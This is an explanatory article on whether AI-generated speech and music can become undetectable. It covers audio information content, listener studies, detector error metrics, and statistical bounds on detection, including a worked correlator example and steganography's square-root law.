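# Can AI-generated audio be made undetectable? Information content, forensic detection and its limits

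## What does it mean for synthetic audio to be detectable?

Synthetic audio is sound produced by a generative model, such as speech in the voice of someone who never said the words, or a song that no band played. Genuine audio is recorded from people, instruments or other real sources. Commercial generators can now read any text aloud in a voice copied from a few seconds of recording, and turn a one-line description into a complete song. Phone menus and digital assistants use synthetic speech, and people losing their voices to motor neurone disease can keep a copy of their own. Criminals use the technology too. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes how a UK energy company lost $243,000 in 2019 to a caller who used AI to imitate the voice of its parent company's chief executive, and how robocalls in a copy of Joe Biden's voice targeted voters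 in the 2024 US primaries.

Researchers have been building software to detect synthetic audio for about a decade. They began with speech, holding an open competition in 2015. Much later, in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) published what they believe was the first general detector of AI-generated music, built at the streaming service Deezer. Generators have improved over the same period, which raises the question of whether they could become so good that no detector works.

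One argument holds that synthetic audio is hard to make undetectable because a recording contains so many measurements. Balasubramaniyan (2023), who runs Pindrop, a company that sells voice-fraud detection to banks and insurers, made this argument to a US Senate forum on AI in *Statement of Vijay A. Balasubramaniyan*, and more briefly to a reporter, Contreras, in *Imitation Game Over?* Even a call-centre phone line, the poorest audio channel in common use, carries 8,000 measurements of a person's speech every second, so a generator's anomalies accumulate quickly.

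Balasubramaniyan's argument suggests a comparison with text, though he did not make it. A minute of talk holds perhaps 150 words, while the same minute on a phone line holds 480,000 measurements. If each measurement can contain a small mistake, and a detector can add those mistakes together, then passing off fake speech as genuine should be much harder than passing off a fake transcript. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, Shulman, who runs the song generator Suno, recalled that his team first expected good music to need models a couple of orders of magnitude beyond what they had, because sound is "not in discrete bits like text is". They got there much sooner, which is some reason for caution about arguments based on the size of the signal.

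The phone-line version also has an obvious weakness. Neighbouring measurements in a recording tend to have similar values, so a generator that gets one right has nearly got the next one right as well. The 8,000 measurements therefore amount to far fewer than 8,000 separate tests, and how many is a large part of the dispute.

The argument applies to recorded sound, not to all music. A MIDI file, which lists notes and timings for an instrument to play, has none of this density. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission, excludes such files because their structure is closer to text.

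### Sounding real and being indistinguishable

"Undetectable" can mean that people cannot hear the difference, and much synthetic audio is already close to that standard. A deepfake researcher writing in Fortune (2025) described synthetic media as "indistinguishable from authentic recordings for ordinary people". Listeners did slightly better than that in the tests collected by Sun and colleagues. In a large online experiment by Mai and colleagues, people spotted fake speech about 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand barely helped. Barrington and colleagues played people voice clones from a commercial system. Listeners took the clone for the same person as the real speaker about 80% of the time, and they correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

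Listeners find AI-generated songs even harder to identify. Scientific American reported an experiment in which people heard two songs, one of them from Suno, and picked out the AI song 53% of the time. When the two songs were similar in style, the figure rose to 66%, probably because fewer irrelevant differences distracted them.

Statistical indistinguishability is a much stricter standard. It compares all the clips a generator might produce, weighted by their probabilities, with all the clips that microphones might record, weighted the same way. The two collections are statistically indistinguishable if no test, even with unlimited computing power, can do better than guessing which collection a clip came from. A generator can fail this standard even if every clip sounds perfect. For example, King (2025) notes in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that some text-to-speech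 systems produce nearly the same rendition of a sentence on separate occasions, which a human talker cannot do. Comparing two renditions can therefore reveal that they are synthetic, even when neither does so alone.

A single clip can also contain a difference that nobody hears. In digital silence, for example, every sample is exactly zero. It sounds like a quiet moment, but a microphone in a real room picks up at least a little noise. Some detectors have looked for digital silence, although it is weak evidence alone, since editing software can put it into a genuine recording.

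Audio that fools listeners can still be caught by a detector. A guest on Science Friday cited Deezer's finding that 97% of listeners cannot tell an AI-generated song from a human one. The detector that Afchar and colleagues built at Deezer reached 99.8% accuracy on music from the kinds of decoder it had trained on. People can also catch what detectors miss. Warren and colleagues, as summarised by Sun and colleagues, found that people correctly flagged some low-quality or robotic clips that detectors missed. Evading one detector proves little, because it may not have been trained on that generator's output. The bitrate argument concerns the strict standard, and holds that audio generators will find it harder than text generators to become statistically indistinguishable from the real thing. King, in a report last revised in November 2026, judges that synthetic speech "is not yet undetectable"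 by automatic systems.

### Samples, bits and spectrograms

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure. A microphone turns it into a varying voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is a *sample*, and the full sequence of samples is the *waveform*. The *sampling rate* is the number of samples per second, which is 8,000 on a basic phone line, 24,000 in most current speech generators, and 44,100 in most recorded music. The *bit depth* is the number of binary digits per sample. Sixteen bits, the usual depth for music, allow 65,536 different values.

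Multiplying these gives the *bitrate*, the number of bits per second. Speech at 24,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample comes to 384,000 bits per second, and stereo music at 44,100 samples per second comes to about 1.4 million. MP3 compression lowers the bitrate, typically to between 192,000 and 320,000 bits per second, by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. A *neural codec*, a pair of neural networks that compresses audio and reconstructs it, can go much lower. Afchar and colleagues tested one such codec, Encodec, at settings from 24,000 down to 3,000 bits per second.

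*Frequency* is how many times per second a vibration repeats, measured in hertz, and we hear it as pitch. A digital recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so a basic phone line carries nothing above 4,000 hertz. Most sounds mix many frequencies, and a *spectrogram* is a picture of that mixture over time. To make one, software cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, measures each frame's energy at each frequency, and lays the frames side by side. Deezer's detector used 0.8-second clips, each of which became 128 frames.

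The same calculation gives a *phase* for each frequency, which is the point the vibration has reached in its cycle. An ordinary spectrogram leaves phase out. The *mel spectrogram*, which many speech generators use, also loses fine detail because it groups the frequencies into about 80 bands, spaced roughly to match human hearing. Turning a mel spectrogram back into a waveform requires filling in both the phase and the fine detail.

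### How a generator produces a waveform

The last part of nearly every current generator fills in that detail. A model that produced the waveform directly would have to handle 24,000 samples for each second of speech, and King notes that current models perform poorly on sequences that long. Designers therefore use one model to produce a compact description of the sound and a *decoder* to expand it into a waveform. A decoder that starts from a spectrogram is called a *vocoder*.

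In a typical system that reads text aloud, a clean-up step first turns "£1.99" into "one pound ninety nine". A language model like those behind chatbots then produces a description of the speech as a sequence of *tokens*, each depending on those before it. A neural codec defines these tokens. It divides audio into frames, usually 25 to 100 a second, and for each frame picks the closest match from a numbered list of learned patterns, the *codebook*. The match is never exact, so a second codebook describes what the first missed, a third describes what is still missing, and so on, typically for 8 to 12 layers. The numbers of the chosen patterns are the tokens. Other systems produce a mel spectrogram instead, often with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step.

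Five seconds of speech is 250 to 400 frames, or 2,000 to 3,200 tokens with eight layers, while the waveform has 120,000 samples. The decoder fills in the rest using what it has learned about genuine recordings. It is already trained against a detector. While the decoder learns to rebuild recordings, a second network learns to tell the rebuilt ones from the originals, and the decoder learns to fool that network.

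Each part of a generator makes different kinds of errors. Errors in the text step are local, such as a misread abbreviation. The model that produces the description makes subtler ones, such as an accent that drifts within a sentence. Decoder errors generally run through the whole signal, and King holds that every decoder leaves them, audible or not. If so, the bitrate argument applies most strongly to the decoder, because a detector can accumulate evidence of a fault that recurs throughout a clip.

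### Kinds of synthetic audio

*Text-to-speech* turns written words into speech. *Voice conversion* takes one person's speech and reproduces it in another person's voice. Many conversion systems copy the original timing, so the synthetic audio can be based on a real human performance. *Voice cloning* creates a synthetic voice from a small amount of someone's speech. The newest systems do this without retraining, by taking a few seconds of the target speaker as an extra input and continuing in that voice. *Song generation* produces singing and accompaniment together, usually from a text description. Afchar and colleagues describe the same two stages there, in which a language model generates the sequence and a decoder turns it into sound.

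Some audio is only partly synthetic. Editing software can replace a few words in a genuine recording, and Balasubramaniyan pointed to a Senate hearing that Senator Richard Blumenthal opened in his own voice before switching to an AI imitation of it. Pindrop scores a recording in three-second segments because real and synthetic speech can be mixed this way. An internet call may also pass someone's real voice through a neural codec, in which case a decoder produces the waveform even though a person said every word.

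### Three ways to recognise it

*Passive detection* uses only the signal, with no help from whoever made the audio. The bitrate argument applies most directly to this method. A *watermark* is an inaudible pattern that a generator embeds in its output so that matching software can recognise it later. A dense signal may help watermarking too, by leaving more room to hide the pattern. A *signed provenance record* accompanies the file and gives the audio's origin. The provider signs the record with a secret key, anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and altering the record makes the check fail. The best-known specification for such records is C2PA.

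Watermarks and signed provenance records depend on cooperation. Balasubramaniyan doubts that anyone could enforce watermarking while open-source generators are freely available. Anyone can also strip a provenance record from a file, and a file without one could be real or synthetic. Serra and colleagues conclude that no single technique is enough and recommend combining several.

Larger providers have reasons to cooperate. The EU's AI Act requires them to mark their output in machine-readable form, and Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content* gives 2 August 2026 as the date this duty takes effect. Engadget's *Suno is adding audio watermarks so AI-generated songs are more easily identifiable* reported that Suno announced the same month that it would start watermarking its songs. Passive detection is the only option for audio that arrives unmarked.

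### Counting a detector's mistakes

A passive detector usually gives each clip a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a clip counts as synthetic. A *false positive* is a genuine clip that the detector labels as synthetic, and a *false negative* is a synthetic clip that it labels as genuine.

Suppose a detector scores five genuine clips at 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.70, and five synthetic clips at 0.30, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The error rates depend on the threshold:

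| Threshold | Genuine clips flagged | Synthetic clips passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.75 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The *equal error rate* (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of mistake are equally frequent, here 20%. It is convenient for comparing detectors, but a detector can be used at other thresholds. A bank that especially wants to avoid flagging real customers as fake would choose a threshold of 0.75 and let more fakes through.

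The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random synthetic clip above a random genuine one, so it needs no threshold. The example has 25 such pairs. The synthetic clip at 0.30 scores above three of the genuine clips, the one at 0.60 scores above four, and the other three score above all five. That makes 22 of the 25 pairs, or an AUROC of 0.88. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. The song experiment with pairs measured nearly the same thing in people, so its 53% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.53 for human listeners. Two collections of audio are statistically indistinguishable when no possible detector can achieve an AUROC above 0.5.

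Companies and newspapers more often quote *accuracy*, the share of all clips that a detector labels correctly, which depends on how many of the clips are synthetic. If one clip in a hundred is synthetic, a program that labels every clip genuine is 99% accurate but detects none of the synthetic ones. Pindrop's claims of over 99% accuracy on familiar generators and 90% on unfamiliar ones are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the test clips were genuine and how many of the genuine clips the software flagged as synthetic.

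## How much information does audio carry, and how much of it do listeners use?

Suppose someone says about 75 words in thirty seconds. A CD-quality stereo recording takes 44,100 × 16 × 2 × 30, or about 42.3 million bits. Speech software often uses one channel at 16,000 samples per second, which takes 7.68 million bits. A neural codec set to 14,000 bits per second, within the range Afchar and colleagues tried with Encodec, needs 420,000. The transcript is about 450 characters with spaces, or 3,600 bits at 8 bits per character, and a good enough compressor can reduce it to a few hundred bits.

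The recording is therefore anywhere from about 100 to about 100,000 times the size of the words, depending on which versions one compares. Much of that spread comes from using the word "information" for four different quantities:

| Quantity | What it counts | Thirty seconds of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Raw bitrate | The bits that the file format sets aside | 42.3 million (CD stereo) or 7.68 million (16,000 samples per second, mono) |
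| Entropy | The bits that remain after ideal lossless compression | At most about 3.6 million (for the mono version) |
| Perceptually relevant bits | The bits that a copy needs in order to sound about as good | Roughly 70,000 to 700,000 |
| Linguistic information | The bits needed to convey the words | Roughly 400 to 1,200 |

### What lossless compression leaves

Raw bitrate depends only on the file format. Saving a recording at 24 bits per sample instead of 16 makes it half as large again, even if the extra eight digits are all zeros. *Entropy* counts only what nobody could have predicted. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and an event with one chance in 1,024 carries 10. Entropy is the average over everything that could happen:

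H = −Σ p log₂ p

A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits per toss, because most tosses land as expected. In a recording, the probability of each sample's value depends on the samples before it. A steady hum has very little entropy because each value can be predicted from earlier ones, while hiss has a lot. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved in 1948 that no lossless compressor can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of its input.

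Nobody knows the true probabilities for speech or text, so researchers use a model's predictions instead. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains that if a model gives a whole sequence the probability P, a technique called arithmetic coding can store that sequence in about −log₂ P bits. Bad predictions add bits on average, so the average compressed size is an upper limit on the entropy.

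Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size. The same model compressed a gigabyte of recorded speech to 21.0%, according to the results table, though the abstract gives 16.4%. FLAC, the standard lossless audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%. By the table's figures, the compressed speech was about two and a half times the size of the compressed text, so speech was less predictable than text to the same model.

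That speech was stored at only 8 bits per sample, which is coarser than almost any audio people distribute. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026) reports much less compression at 16 bits. On audiobook speech at 16,000 samples per second, FLAC shrank the files by a factor of 1.74, a language model trained on text by 1.64, and the best model trained on audio by 2.11. For commercial music at CD quality, the factors were 1.74 for FLAC and 1.86 for the best model. Long and colleagues interpret the small gains over FLAC as a sign that FLAC is already close to the entropy limit.

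Compressing the thirty-second clip by a factor of 2.11 leaves about 3.6 million of its 7.68 million bits, or 7.6 bits per sample. Exploiting the resemblance between neighbouring samples only about halves the file. This seems to support the bitrate argument, since the unpredictable part of the recording is still thousands of times larger than the transcript.

### Most of the entropy is noise

What remains after compression, though, is mostly noise. Long and colleagues trained a single model on 24-bit commercial music and then used it to compress the same music at three levels of precision. It shrank the 8-bit version by a factor of 3.4, the 16-bit version by 1.78 and the 24-bit version by 1.49. Dividing each bit depth by its factor gives the bits that survive per sample:

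| Bits per sample before compression | Bits per sample after |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 9.0 |
| 24 | 16.1 |

Going from 8 to 16 binary digits adds 6.6 bits of entropy, and going from 16 to 24 adds another 7.1. Eight completely random digits would add 8 bits, so the finer digits are close to random, at least for this model. Long and colleagues suggest that much of the information in the last digits of 24-bit music may be inaudible noise.

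The noise comes from many sources, including the microphone's electronics, the air in the room, traffic outside and the speaker's breath. Some of it is part of speech, since turbulent air produces the sounds "s" and "f". Kleijn, Lim and colleagues (2017), in *Wavenet based low rate speech coding*, plotted the information rate over a fifth of a second of speech. The rate was high during a hissing consonant and low during the voiced sound after it.

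Very little noise is enough to produce numbers this large. Random noise with a bell-shaped distribution has an entropy of about log₂ σ + 2.05 bits per sample, where σ is its standard deviation, measured in steps of the 16-bit scale. To reach 7.6 bits per sample, σ has to be about 46 steps, on a scale that runs to 32,768 in each direction. A hiss at about 0.14% of the maximum level would therefore have as much entropy per sample as the audiobook recordings, though some of the recordings' unpredictability comes from the voice.

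A forger doesn't need to reproduce any particular noise. A record of a million fair coin tosses contains a million bits of entropy, but anyone with a coin can produce another such record, and no test could show which is the original. Entropy measures how many different recordings a microphone might have produced, but it is a poor guide to how hard it is to make another.

The noise in a real recording has more structure than a series of coin tosses. A microphone picks up some frequencies better than others, a room adds its own echoes, and breaths tend to come at the start of phrases. A generator has to reproduce these patterns, so the difficulty of forging audio depends on how complicated they are and how well the generator has learned them. The bit count alone is not enough to judge that difficulty.

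### What a copy needs in order to sound right

Kleijn and colleagues tested whether the exact noise matters to listeners. They used WaveNet, a neural network that produces sound one sample at a time, in two ways. In the first, the sender transmitted about 42,000 bits per second, enough for the receiver to rebuild an 8-bit copy of the original waveform exactly. In the second, the sender transmitted only 2,400 bits per second describing the pitch, loudness, broad shape of the spectrum and how strongly the voice was vibrating, and WaveNet generated a new waveform to fit that description.

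Twenty-one people rated several versions of eight sentences, and the ratings fell into two clear groups. Three older coders running at 2,400 bits per second were rated poorly. The WaveNet version at the same bitrate was rated well, as were the version at 42,000 bits per second and a mobile-phone codec at about 23,000.

The arithmetic behind this is the chain rule for entropy. Write Θ for the description and S for the waveform:

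H(S, Θ) = H(Θ) + H(S | Θ)

The total information in the description and the waveform is the information in the description plus the uncertainty about the waveform that remains once the description is known. Here the description accounts for at most 2,400 bits per second and the remaining uncertainty for about 42,000. In a thirty-second clip, at most 72,000 bits come from the speaker and about 1.26 million from a random number generator, and listeners were still satisfied with the result. Text-to-speech works in much the same way, except that another model generates the description.

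The choice of description is partly random too. In King's example, a speaker might stress any one of the three words in "I like apples". If the three options are equally likely, choosing one takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Older systems tended to average the possible readings, which may produce something nobody would say. Current systems pick a reading at random, and if the model has learned the right probabilities, the result is probably something a person could have said.

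Phone networks also show how little of the signal speech needs. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), telephone codecs keep speech intelligible at 4,750 to 23,850 bits per second. A forgery must be convincing as well as intelligible, so these figures probably understate what a forger has to get right. Music needs more bits, although Long and colleagues note that neural codecs can match the perceived quality of MP3 with about a tenth of the bits.

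A codec that sounds good can still produce a poor copy of the waveform. Long and colleagues tried using neural codecs for lossless compression by storing the codec's version of a song together with the corrections needed to recover the original. With DAC, a widely used codec, the average correction was about 1,600 steps on the 16-bit scale, compared with 156 for the simple predictor inside FLAC. The files shrank by a factor of only about 1.2, compared with 1.8 for FLAC, and with Encodec they grew. This happens because developers train these codecs to sound right to people rather than to minimize the error in each sample.

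### How much the words contain

The words in the clip carry very little information by comparison. Researchers can estimate how much by asking people to guess the next character of a text. *Information Theory and Language* describes an experiment in which Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii collected over 100,000 such guesses from 683 people. The results imply that English carries about 1.4 bits per character, or 1.22 counting only the best-performing trials. Language models guess better than people, which lowers the estimate to about 1 bit. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reaches the same value and notes that it agrees with an estimate by Shannon. At that rate, the transcript's 450 characters hold about 450 bits.

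English has about 40 distinct speech sounds. If all were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits. *Alternatives to speech in low bit rate communication systems* (2010) calculates that speech at ten sounds per second would then carry 53 bits per second. The true rate is lower because some sounds are more common than others.

Coupé, Oh, Dediu and Pellegrino made the best-known measurement in 2019. They recorded ten native speakers of each of 17 languages reading the same 15 short texts, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*. For each language, they multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information per syllable, which they estimated from how well the preceding syllable predicts each one. Cosmos' *Fast talking languages don't convey more information* gives a range from 4.3 to 9.1 syllables per second,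 and from 4.8 bits per syllable in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. The resulting information rates varied much less, at around 39 bits per second. At that rate, a language with 8 bits per syllable needs about five syllables a second, and one with 4.8 needs about eight.

An estimate of 39 bits per second is probably still too high, because listeners predict from much more than the last syllable. Kamper (2026), in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, shows that with perfect predictions the estimate would be the same whether one counted sounds, syllables or words. If "York" always followed "New", it would carry zero bits, so treating "New York" as one unit would not lower the total. With real models the choice matters a little. A small language model trained on audiobook transcripts gave 29.6 bits per second counting sounds and 28.1 counting words. A model with 3 billion parameters,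 working from ordinary spelling, gave 25.3.

*From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) estimates that English conversation carries even less, about 13 bits per second, partly because so much of what people say is filler. The estimate is based on nearly 660,000 words of recorded conversation. Thirty seconds of speech would then carry about 400 bits in conversation, 760 in an audiobook and 1,170 at the rate from Coupé and colleagues. These figures exclude the speaker's identity and manner, but Kleijn and colleagues argue that those change too slowly to add much, and put the true information rate of speech below 100 bits per second.

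A listener needs about 25 bits per second to follow the words of the audiobook. Judging by the codecs, the sound needs between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of bits per second to be convincing. The recording's entropy is about 121,000 bits per second.

### How well listeners do

If listeners use so little of the signal, a generator can fool them even when it gets most of the signal wrong. The listening tests support this, though in most of them people do better than guessing.

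Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone 220 people, each from two short recordings. They asked 300 listeners to label single clips, averaging about five seconds, as real or AI-generated. Half the clips were real, but the listeners didn't know this. Listeners correctly labelled 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones, or 64% overall. On the clones, 21% of the listeners did no better than chance.

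Another 304 people, who weren't told that some voices were synthetic, heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the typical listener said "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, the typical rate was 83%. For two different people with similar voices, it was 11%, so listeners weren't saying "same" to everything.

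Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. Everyone who heard them correctly judged six clips, all of them real recordings with "ums", mouth clicks and background noise. Many participants said they listened for noise, but Barrington and colleagues found that the amount of background noise had no significant effect on how well people judged. They suggest that someone who suspects a caller should ask open-ended questions, which draw out longer and less scripted replies.

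Replaying a clip is less useful than hearing more speech, because a replay gives the listener no new evidence. Nautilus reports that in the experiment by Mai and colleagues, repeated listening didn't help. Whether the speech was English or Mandarin also made no difference, as long as the listener was fluent in it.

People do worse when they aren't concentrating on one voice. *As Good as a Coin Toss*, a preregistered study (the researchers fixed the plan in advance), showed 1,276 people images, video and audio in a format like a social media feed. They correctly told real from synthetic 53.7% of the time on audio alone and 51.2% of the time overall. On audio, they did slightly better in languages they spoke (55.3%) than in foreign ones (52.3%). Self-reported knowledge of synthetic media made no difference.

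The overall score doesn't show how strongly participants were biased towards calling things real. Across all media, they correctly identified 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of the synthetic ones, so they called 61.2% of the synthetic items real. Someone who couldn't tell the two apart would call the same share of each real, and these participants came very close to that.

Other recent work also finds that voice clones sound realistic and that listeners retain some ability to detect AI-generated voices. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* reports that people in an experiment rated voice clones as realistic as recordings. Live Science's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* adds that this was not true of synthetic voices that didn't copy a particular person. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces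 and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), people distinguished real from AI-generated voices significantly better than chance.

The most quoted figure for music is Deezer's 97%, the share of people who failed a listening test in a 2025 survey that the polling firm Ipsos ran for the company. Participants heard two AI-generated songs and one made by humans. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, someone tossing a coin for each song would fail 87.5% of the time. The 97% failure rate is therefore not far from what guessing would produce, and it doesn't mean that 97% of individual judgements were wrong. The test with pairs of songs that Scientific American reported is easier to interpret.

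Deezer's figures also give some idea of what happens outside a test. In the *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one such track. These were different groups, and one AI track in a large library is easy to overlook even for someone with a good ear. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much attention people pay than of what they can hear.

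These results all concern human listeners. In the experiment by Kleijn and colleagues, scores from a standard program that compares speech with the original did not match the listeners' judgements. The WaveNet speech at 2,400 bits per second scored 2.9, no better than one of the older coders that listeners disliked, while the version that reproduced the waveform scored 4.7. Speaker-recognition software had an equal error rate of 15.8% on the WaveNet speech, against 8.4% on the 8-bit original, although people's ability to recognise the speaker hardly suffered.

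Neither program was built to detect synthetic audio, and the scoring program had the original for comparison, which a detector normally doesn't have. But a detector has every sample, and in the thirty-second clip the samples include roughly 3 million bits of entropy beyond what a good codec would keep for a human listener. Whether a detector can use those bits depends on how closely the generator's noise matches the statistics of real noise, which a listening test can't measure.

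## Why should a longer, denser signal be harder to forge?

The *total variation distance*, or TV, measures how much two sources of data differ. It is the largest gap between their probabilities for the same event. If a fair coin lands heads 50% of the time and a bent coin 60%, the TV between one toss of each is 0.1. A TV of 0 means the two sources are identical, and a TV of 1 means no outcome could come from both.

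For audio, the two sources are genuine recordings and a generator's output. A detector with a fixed threshold flags some set of clips. Its false positive rate is the probability that a genuine clip falls in that set, and its detection rate is the probability that a synthetic clip does. By the definition of total variation distance (TV), the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most the TV between the two sources.

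Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on the AUROC of any detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula can be derived by plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every threshold. The AUROC is the area under this curve, which lies within a square with sides of length 1. The detection rate can't exceed the false positive rate plus TV, so the area under the curve always excludes a triangle in the top left corner whose two short sides have length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle's area from the square's shows that the AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is the same formula rearranged.

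At a TV of 0.2, no detector can achieve an AUROC above 0.68, even with unlimited computing power. At 0.5 the limit is 0.875. Practical uses often need more than that. Sadasivan and colleagues calculate that catching 90% of AI-written essays while flagging only 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89. Even the best detector may not reach the limit the formula gives. On one toss of the bent coin, for instance, the best possible AUROC is 0.55, but the formula's limit is 0.595.

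Sadasivan and colleagues wrote about text, but the proof works for any two sources. They argued that detection gets harder over time because the output of better generators has a smaller TV from human writing. To support this, they compared human web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model. There are too many possible texts to estimate the TV directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated TV fell as the models grew. Grouping words can only hide differences, so the true TV was at least as large as these estimates.

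### Adding up small differences

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one observation to use. For example, a single toss is weak evidence of whether a coin is bent. In a hundred tosses, a fair coin gives about 50 heads and a coin bent to land heads 60% of the time gives about 60, with each count typically varying by about 5. Counting heads then distinguishes the two coins with an AUROC of about 0.92.

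For n independent samples, the reply rests on a standard result about the TV between the two whole collections:

TV(n samples) = 1 − e^(−nC + smaller terms)

C is the *Chernoff information*, a measure of how different single samples are, and it is above zero whenever the two sources differ at all. With enough samples, the TV therefore approaches 1 and the best detector's errors shrink exponentially, however small the difference. Chakraborty and colleagues also estimate that the number of samples needed grows as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so if a generator halves the distance, the detector needs four times as many samples. Their example was a social media account that has posted many times.

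This is compatible with the ceiling from Sadasivan and colleagues, because the total variation distance (TV) in their formula depends on the sample the detector receives. TV is larger for a page than for a sentence from the same writer. The disagreement is over whether detectors will usually have enough material, and whether generators will improve faster than the material grows.

Four years earlier, Agarwal and Varshney (2019) had made a similar argument in *Limits of Deepfake Detection* about images from generative adversarial networks, in which one network is trained to fool another, much as audio decoders are. If the detector's false positive rate stays fixed, the share of fakes that it misses is at most roughly e^(−2n·TV²), where n is the number of pixels and TV is the distance for one pixel. For a million pixels, the bound is about 14% at a TV of 0.001 and about 0.03% at a TV of 0.002.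 They concluded that if people trusted only very high-resolution images, a forger would need an extremely accurate generator.

This is the bitrate argument applied to pixels instead of audio samples, and it has the same weakness. Agarwal and Varshney assumed that every pixel is drawn independently from one distribution, which they said they did to simplify the test. They also sketched a version with separate patches for eyes, hair and so on, but the patches are still independent of each other.

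### A worked example

Suppose genuine audio is pure noise, with each sample drawn independently from a bell-shaped distribution. Suppose also that a generator copies this noise perfectly, except that it shifts every sample up or down by 0.001 standard deviations in a fixed pattern. If the standard deviation is 1,000 steps on the 16-bit scale, each sample is off by one step.

A detector that has the pattern can multiply each sample by +1 where the pattern goes up and by −1 where it goes down, and then add the results. Engineers call this a *correlator*, and here no other detector does better. On a genuine clip of n samples, the total averages zero and fluctuates by about √n. On a synthetic clip, it averages 0.001 × n. The fault therefore moves the total by 0.001 × √n standard deviations, and

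AUROC = Φ(0.001 × √n / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-shaped random number falls below z standard deviations. The √2 is there because the AUROC compares two clips, and both fluctuate.

| Clip | Samples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 text tokens | 100 | 0.503 |
| 30 seconds on a phone line | 240,000 | 0.64 |
| 30 seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second | 480,000 | 0.69 |
| 30 seconds of CD-quality stereo | 2.6 million | 0.875 |
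| Five-minute song in CD-quality stereo | 26.5 million | above 0.999 |

A tiny fault that is undetectable in a paragraph of text is obvious in a song. But the detector still needs a lot of audio to be useful. Catching 90% of fakes with a 1% false positive rate takes 13 million samples, which is about two and a half minutes of CD-quality stereo or nearly 14 minutes of speech at 16,000 samples per second.

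The exponential improvement also appears only in long signals. The Chernoff information in this example is 0.001²/8, so the exponential term shrinks by a factor of e for every 8 million samples. Thirty seconds of speech is much shorter than that, and at such lengths the detector's advantage grows only with the square root of the length.

### When the detector doesn't have the pattern

A detector that doesn't know the fault's pattern can still measure the clip's total energy by squaring every sample and adding up the squares. The fault adds a little energy whether it pushes samples up or down, but squaring makes a small number much smaller, so the average squared sample rises only from 1 to 1.000001. Across n samples, the fault raises the total by 0.001² × √(n/2) standard deviations. For the five-minute song that is 0.0036, which gives an AUROC of 0.501.

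To reach an AUROC of 0.95, the correlator needs about a minute of CD-quality stereo, while the energy test needs nearly four years. If the pattern's ups and downs are completely random, the energy test is close to the best possible test without the pattern. A high bitrate therefore helps a detector that has the pattern but is almost useless to one that has no information about it.

Real detectors fall between these extremes, and even a little information about the pattern helps a lot. Suppose a detector has a list of a million possible patterns, one of which is correct. It can try them all, but it must raise its threshold because a million attempts will produce some high totals by chance. It then needs about nine minutes of CD-quality stereo to catch 90% of fakes with 1% false positives, compared with two and a half minutes if it has the exact pattern. The threshold rises very slowly with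 the length of the list, so a much longer list would require only a little more audio.

In practice, developers supply this information by training the detector on examples of a generator's output. The detector can then look for faults that recur in every example, although a new generator may have different faults.

### The square-root law

Researchers in *steganography*, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking files, worked out the same mathematics earlier. Hiding a message in a photo changes some of its pixels, and a detector tries to tell the altered photo from an untouched one. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) gives the main result as a square-root law, in which the amount someone can safely hide grows only with the square root of the space available.

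Ker's proof uses a file of n random bits. Hiding m bits shifts the number of ones by an amount proportional to m, while chance alone shifts it by about √n. If m grows faster than √n as files get larger, a detector that counts ones becomes arbitrarily accurate. If m grows more slowly, the accuracy of every possible detector falls toward that of random guessing.

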